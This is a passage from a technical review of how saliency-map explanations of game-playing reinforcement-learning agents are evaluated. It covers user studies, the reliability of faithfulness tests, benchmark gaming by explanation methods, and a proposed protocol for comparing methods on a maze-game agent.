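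*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test with 133 people and three Pac-Man agents. One agent was trained on the ordinary game score, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one was trained on the score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants watched videos of the agents playing, which showed either random moments or those in which the agent's choice mattered most, measured by the gap between its two highest Q-values. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps laid over the game in green.

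In one task, participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. In another, they chose which of two agents played better and earned a bonus if they were right.

| Task | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Important moments | Important moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking important objects, points | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
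| Choosing the better agent, correct | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Showing people important moments clearly helped them pick the right objects, with or without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to how well people picked objects or chose the better agent. The effect came closest to significance when people chose the better agent from random moments (p = 0.062). Among people who saw important moments, those with maps also wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088).

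These p-values come from one-sided tests for improvement. When people picked objects from random moments, their score fell by half with maps (p = 0.965). A one-sided test for harm would have given about 0.035, so the evidence that maps hurt in this case is stronger than the evidence that they helped in the other two. With so many comparisons, though, none of the three results is secure.

Satisfaction was also no higher with the maps on either task, and some participants complained that the green areas were hard to see or not useful. Even on the object-picking task, participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers.

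People who use a map may misread it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its saliency was spread over the screen. They took this to mean that the agent was considering more information, but it hadn't yet learned what was important.

The method may also be partly to blame. When Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on their version of LRP, they found that the maps depended on the learned weights but reflected too little of the fully connected layers, so they were poor at distinguishing between actions. The study is therefore good evidence against showing these maps as video overlays to untrained people, but weaker evidence against other saliency methods. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) nevertheless took the study as a reason to replace saliency maps with a breakdown of the expected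 rewards.

### Spotting a flawed agent and repairing it

The most encouraging result for saliency comes from a small survey by Greydanus and colleagues, who showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents. One agent had learned to copy an expert from hint pixels, and the other, a control, had learned from the game. The students watched the plain videos first, then the same videos with saliency maps, and after each viewing said which agent had the more robust strategy.

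| Answer | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-pixel agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The students also had to say what information each agent mainly used. From the plain video, 67.7% said the hint-pixel agent used the ball. With saliency, the same percentage said it used the hint pixels.

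Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group saw them twice, so some students might have changed their answers only because they had a second look or because the researchers asked again. But students who switched generally explained that they had seen the hint-pixel agent attending to "the green dots", so the maps probably caused much of the change.

The survey included only the blur method, so we can't tell from it whether that method helps more than others. The flaw was also ideal for a saliency map, because the agent relied on one particular place on the screen. A map would help much less with an agent that relies on the right objects but responds to them wrongly.

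Spotting a flaw is only the first step in correcting an agent. Some developers, such as Rosynski and colleagues, reportedly fixed an agent after looking at its maps, but these anecdotes don't show whether they would have found the fault as quickly without the maps.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure directly how much an explanation method helps repair an agent. They would give a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method to a coding language model, which could use the method freely within a budget. They would then score how well the repaired agent performs. One planned fault makes an agent give too little weight to distant rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. For comparison, the language model would also attempt each repair without an explanation method.

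The proposed benchmark would avoid asking anyone whether an explanation seemed helpful, but in August 2026 it was still a plan, with no results. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method that helps a language model repair an agent may not help a person do so.

### Which maps help a chess player?

Of these user studies, only the one by Puri and colleagues compares saliency methods with each other. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map of Stockfish's move, computed with one of three scoring formulas.

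| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur method's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Plain drop in Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did best with SARFA, and they were faster with it than without a map. If every player attempted every puzzle and the conditions were equally common, each percentage is based on about 150 answers. SARFA's lead over no map would then be nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because answers from the same player or about the same puzzle are not independent. Puri and colleagues don't report a statistical test.

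The other two formulas seem to have made players perform worse. Puri and colleagues say that the blur method's formula often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They also write that the plain drop was marginally better than no map, but in their table players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with it as with no map, and took longer. Either the sentence or the table must be wrong, so it is unclear which formula did worst.

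A map can therefore help or harm, and the choice of formula can matter a great deal. But the players were trying to find the best move, not to understand Stockfish. Stockfish's move was presumably the solution, so a map that highlighted the pieces involved in it gave them a hint.

### A useful map may not be a faithful one

Experts marked the important pieces in the annotated chess positions without examining Stockfish. Marks like theirs might have helped the players even more than SARFA's maps did. To find out whether a benefit comes from information about the agent, researchers could compare maps of that agent with expert marks or with maps of a different agent.

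A faithful map can also distract people, for example by correctly showing that White's queen affects Stockfish's evaluation when they are looking for the bishop move. The low score for the blur method's formula is therefore a good reason not to use the formula for teaching tactics, but the score doesn't show that the formula misrepresents what changes the program's outputs.

A null result is just as hard to interpret. The map may be wrong, or it may be right but too hard to read, or people may already know enough about the game to do without it. Human performance shows whether a map is useful for a particular task and audience, but researchers need a separate test of whether it is faithful.

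The two questions are most closely related when an agent behaves in a way people don't expect. In the position with the cherry, a map that only highlighted what a human player would want might have pointed left, and people who trusted it would have predicted the wrong move. Positions like this are a better test of whether people are learning about the agent than positions where the agent makes the obvious move.

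## How should a comparison be designed when the tests disagree?

The tests in the previous sections often rank the same saliency methods differently. Some of this disagreement comes from noise and small details in how researchers run a test, and some comes from the tests measuring different things. Anyone comparing methods for their own agent has to account for both.

### How reliable are the tests?

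Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured how consistent the results of saliency tests are, as psychologists do with questionnaires. They trained one classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and ships. They made saliency maps of 10,000 images with the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They used an edge detector as a baseline.

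A deletion test scored the saliency maps by removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the top-ranked or the lowest-ranked. Another test changed one pixel at a time and correlated the effects with the map's scores. Each test had two versions, one replacing pixels with the average colour and the other with random colours.

When the top-ranked pixels were deleted first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best if the average colour replaced them, and DeepSHAP did best if random colours did. When the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and the gradient multiplied by the input coming last. Each image's scores on the one-pixel test and top-first deletion correlated only weakly, between 0.00 and 0.34 depending on the method.

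To measure consistency between images, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if a test ranks the methods identically for every image and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was unusually consistent. With random colours instead of the average colour, it fell further, to 0.13.

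The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, and one method may really be better on frogs and another on ships. But with a low alpha, the method with the best average may not produce the best map for a particular image, which matters to a developer who wants to explain a single decision.

The reversal is a bigger problem because testing more images wouldn't remove it. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. The edge detector can therefore win without using any information about the classifier.

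Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied only one classifier, so their results show that these tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise researchers to use several tests, find out why the scores vary and look for ways to trick each test. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how the classifier is trained. That may improve a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an agent that has already been trained.

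### Why small details change the winner

The choice of replacement pixels can change which pixel seems more important, even for a very simple model. Suppose the output is three times the brightness of pixel A plus the brightness of pixel B, where A is dark (0.1) and B is bright (0.9). Painting A black lowers the output by 0.3, and painting B black lowers it by 0.9, so B seems more important. Adding random brightness that averages 0.5 raises the output by about 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A seems more important.

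In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal when a deletion test sets pixels to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds random noise. They also tested more than 15 methods on a photograph classifier and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They warn that someone could choose the replacement to favour a particular method.

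Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 kinds of replacement, but this doesn't make insertion the better test. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still very unlike anything the classifier normally sees, so the rankings could be stable because the test makes the same mistake every time.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found similar problems with a classifier of breast MRI scans. Their deletion test, where lower scores are better, barely distinguished the best method (0.346) from random maps (0.355) when they replaced patches with a black darker than anything in the scans. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's attention mechanism, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random maps scored 0.512. A DQN with only convolutional and fully connected layers has no attention mechanism to block.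 But replacing patches with the darkest value in each scan also separated the best method (0.323) from random maps (0.476), so a less extreme replacement may be enough.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that methods can perform differently on a test because they explain different things. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on the deletion test when its maps explained a particular diagnosis. When the researchers averaged its maps over all three diagnoses, it did better than random but worse than every other method they tested without specifying a diagnosis. The same problem arises when researchers compare a map of everything that affects an agent with a map of why it chose one action.

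Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such differences are to be expected because a map can be interpreted in several ways. A highlighted ghost could mean that the agent would choose differently without the ghost, or that the ghost alone is enough to produce the choice. The highlighting could also predict how far the output would change. They rewrote eight existing tests in a common form and found that they differ in which inputs they compare, what response counts as support for the map and how they combine the results.

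They conclude that researchers should choose the test that fits the explanation's intended use, rather than search for a single correct test. Their analysis covers models that make predictions, but the argument applies equally well to an agent's outputs. Some disagreements are still a problem, though, because even a well-chosen test can give noisy results.

### What people do without a trusted test

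For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey, 14 participants said they had met this problem at work. Seven of them resolved it with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five described no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

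The researchers also measured the disagreement on a photograph classifier. The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had an average correlation of 0.001, so they were essentially unrelated. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a correlation of 0.90, but both scored the same ready-made segments of each photograph, which probably made agreement easier. Voting among methods is therefore risky, because several similar methods can outvote a better one.

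### What does a high score prove if the method trained for the test?

Someone who knew that a deletion test would paint pixels black could try thousands of pixel orders and keep the one that lowered the Q-value fastest. That order might work because the network reacts oddly to scattered black dots, which never occur in the game. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing tests. For text models, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easy it is to optimise for tests that remove parts of the input.

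In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) treat optimisation as the goal and argue that a single map can be optimal on ten faithfulness tests at once. Four of these tests compare the total saliency of a region with the effect of removing it. Guo and colleagues assume that some map tracks these effects as well as possible for every collection of regions, and prove that the map's ranking is also optimal on the other six tests, which include insertion and deletion.

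The proof depends on that map existing, but no such map can exist for some agents. One example is the Pac-Man agent that reacts to two ghosts in the same way as to one. Suppose the ghosts contribute 0.6 to an output as long as at least one is visible, and a pellet adds 0.3. The table shows the output after revealing or hiding one object and then two, in the order a map ranks them.

| Order | Insertion (high is better) | Deletion (low is better) |
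|---|---|---|
| Ghost, pellet, other ghost | 0.6, then 0.9 | 0.9, then 0.6 |
| Ghost, other ghost, pellet | 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.9, then 0.3 |
| Pellet, ghost, other ghost | 0.3, then 0.9 | 0.6, then 0.6 |

Ranking the pellet between the ghosts gives the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. No map can be optimal on both tests for this agent.

In practice, Guo and colleagues train a neural network to come as close as it can. For images, they first make maps with 14 existing methods, then discard near-duplicates and any map that scores poorly on one of the ten tests. Their network learns to imitate the remaining maps, and then to make the scores it gives regions match the effects of removing them. On 12 tasks with images, text or tables, it had or tied for the best average rank over the ten tests.

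The researchers had used these same ten tests to select the training maps. The comparison also put two rival methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, at a disadvantage because they had only ten samples per map. Huber and colleagues used at least 1,000 for LIME on Atari agents.

The high scores are good evidence that the network has learned to predict the effect of removing parts of an input in a particular way. Optimising for this is fine if it is what the user wants to know. But the scores are weak evidence that the maps are faithful in any broader sense, because the tests influenced how the maps were produced.

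The trained network also makes its maps from the input alone, without running the model it explains. Randomising the model's weights would therefore not change the maps until the network was retrained. If the agent is still learning, the maps could soon be out of date. A fairer test would use something that played no part in the network's training, such as a planted cue or a change to the game.

### Settings can matter as much as methods

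Researchers can fit a method to a test by adjusting its settings, even without training a network. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* searched through 4,918 combinations of settings, which is unusually thorough. Huber and colleagues warn that tuning by eye instead can produce convincing maps that don't match the agent's reasoning.

Testing every combination on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so the researchers looked for ten states that could represent the full set. They compared 22 candidate sets, ten of them random and the rest chosen by versions of an algorithm that picks important and varied moments of play. They used each set to rank 28 settings of occlusion on Pac-Man, then compared the ranking with the one from all 1,000 states. The best set, whose states were very different from one another, had a rank correlation of 0.96 for the advantage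 and 0.95 for the Q-value. When the algorithm allowed the states to be more alike, it did worse than random selection.

These correlations are probably a little too high, because they come from the best of 22 sets. They also cover only one method and one game, while the researchers chose states this way for all five methods and all four games. Still, they suggest that a few varied states can be enough to choose settings.

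The search didn't give every method the same opportunity. The blur method had ten settings to choose from, SARFA had 20 and occlusion had 40, while RISE and LIME together had more than 4,800. More settings give a method more chances to score well by luck. But the three-second limit ruled out RISE with 3,000 masks, which took about five seconds, and some versions of LIME, which took up to 34 seconds. RISE and LIME might have scored better with a longer limit.

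Huber and colleagues also tuned the methods on the same kind of insertion test that they later reported, and took the ten tuning states from the same stream of play as the 1,000 final ones. Ten states could hardly have affected the averages. Reusing the same kind of test matters more, because settings that do well on insertion during tuning will tend to do well on it again. The randomisation results don't have this problem because they played no part in the tuning.

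They also combined the scores for the advantage and the Q-value, with both black and noise replacements, into one number, so each method got a single compromise setting for several different questions. They recommend that future work define the question first and then search for settings that suit it.

### A protocol for one agent

Suppose a DQN that plays a maze game like Ms. Pac-Man sometimes turns towards a ghost. Its developer wants a saliency method that shows why the agent turns one way instead of another, and is considering SARFA, occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

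Before making any maps, the developer writes down which output to explain and what "removed" means. The question is about the choice of action, so the output is the advantage, not the Q-value. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM can all explain the advantage too, so SARFA doesn't win just because the other methods were explaining a different output. "Removed" means that an object is missing from the maze in all four frames the agent receives, with the corridor behind it drawn normally.

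Fixing these choices early also prevents the developer from picking a favourable test afterwards. Two outputs, two replacement colours, and a choice of insertion or deletion make eight possible tests. If the four methods were equally good and the results were independent, each method would have a 90% chance of winning at least one test (1 − 0.75⁸). The tests overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but a developer who reported only one test could still easily make a preferred method look best.

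Next, the developer records 60 games and has a program choose ten junctions at random from each, so that nobody can pick frames on which a method happens to look good. The games need random opening moves, because a deterministic agent in a deterministic game would otherwise play the same game 60 times. Turns towards ghosts may be rare, so the developer can collect extra examples and report those results separately.

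Twenty games are for tuning and 40 for the final comparison. Splitting by frame instead would put near-copies in both sets, because each input to the agent shares three of its four frames with the next. Even junctions further apart in one game resemble each other, so the 400 final junctions contain less information than 400 independent ones. With m junctions per game and a correlation of ρ between scores from the same game, n junctions are worth about

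n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the 400 junctions are worth about 108. The developer can allow for this by averaging the difference between two methods within each game and calculating the uncertainty from the 40 averages. Otherwise, a chance difference could look like a firm result.

Every method should get the same tuning budget, for example 20 settings and two seconds per map. Otherwise, a carefully tuned favourite could beat a method left on poor default settings. Grad-CAM has few settings beyond the choice of layer and may not need the whole budget. Reporting the scores for default settings as well shows how much of each result came from tuning.

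The developer also scores random maps and an edge detector's output the same way. These baselines show how high a method could score by chance or just by finding objects.

Before comparing methods, the developer randomises the agent's output layer and investigates any method whose maps barely change. The comparison uses two tests with different weaknesses. In the first, the developer removes each ghost and pellet from the game in turn and checks how well the map's ranking of objects matches the resulting changes in advantage. This test uses the real agent and ordinary-looking frames, but can miss objects that matter only in combination. In the second, the developer trains another agent on a version of the game where a coloured square signals a bonus for going left, confirms that the agent uses the square, and measures the share of saliency that falls on it. This test has a known answer but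 uses a different agent. Insertion and deletion tests that both black out pixels would be a poorer pair, because the same unnatural frames could distort both results.

Xiong and colleagues provide code, trained agents and about 4,000 recorded frames each for Breakout and Pong, which a developer could use for practice. Their benchmark also measures stability, or how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. A map that never changed would be perfectly stable, so this score can't replace a test of faithfulness.

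Suppose the two main tests gave these invented results:

| Map | Correlation with effects of removing objects | Saliency on the planted square |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 0.62 | 35% |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 | 70% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 12% |
| Edge detector | 0.28 | 6% |
| Random map | 0.00 | 2% |

SARFA, occlusion and integrated gradients all have an average rank of 2, so reporting only the average would hide the conflict between the tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, recommends using varied tests and reporting where they disagree. The conflict can also suggest another experiment. Integrated gradients favours bright pixels when the reference image is black, so the developer could repeat the second test with a darker square. If integrated gradients lost its lead, the square's brightness would probably explain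 the original result.

Finally, several people look at the maps in random order, with the same colour scale and the methods' names hidden. Knowing the names can affect their choices. When Krishna and colleagues asked participants to choose between two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory, stability or publication date, often without mentioning the explanation itself. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which hiding the names wouldn't prevent. The developer should therefore ask viewers to predict what the agent would do if a particular ghost were missing, rather than ask which map they prefer. Some viewers will still recognise Grad-CAM by its coarse patches, so the developer should record who guessed the method and check whether their answers differ from the others'.
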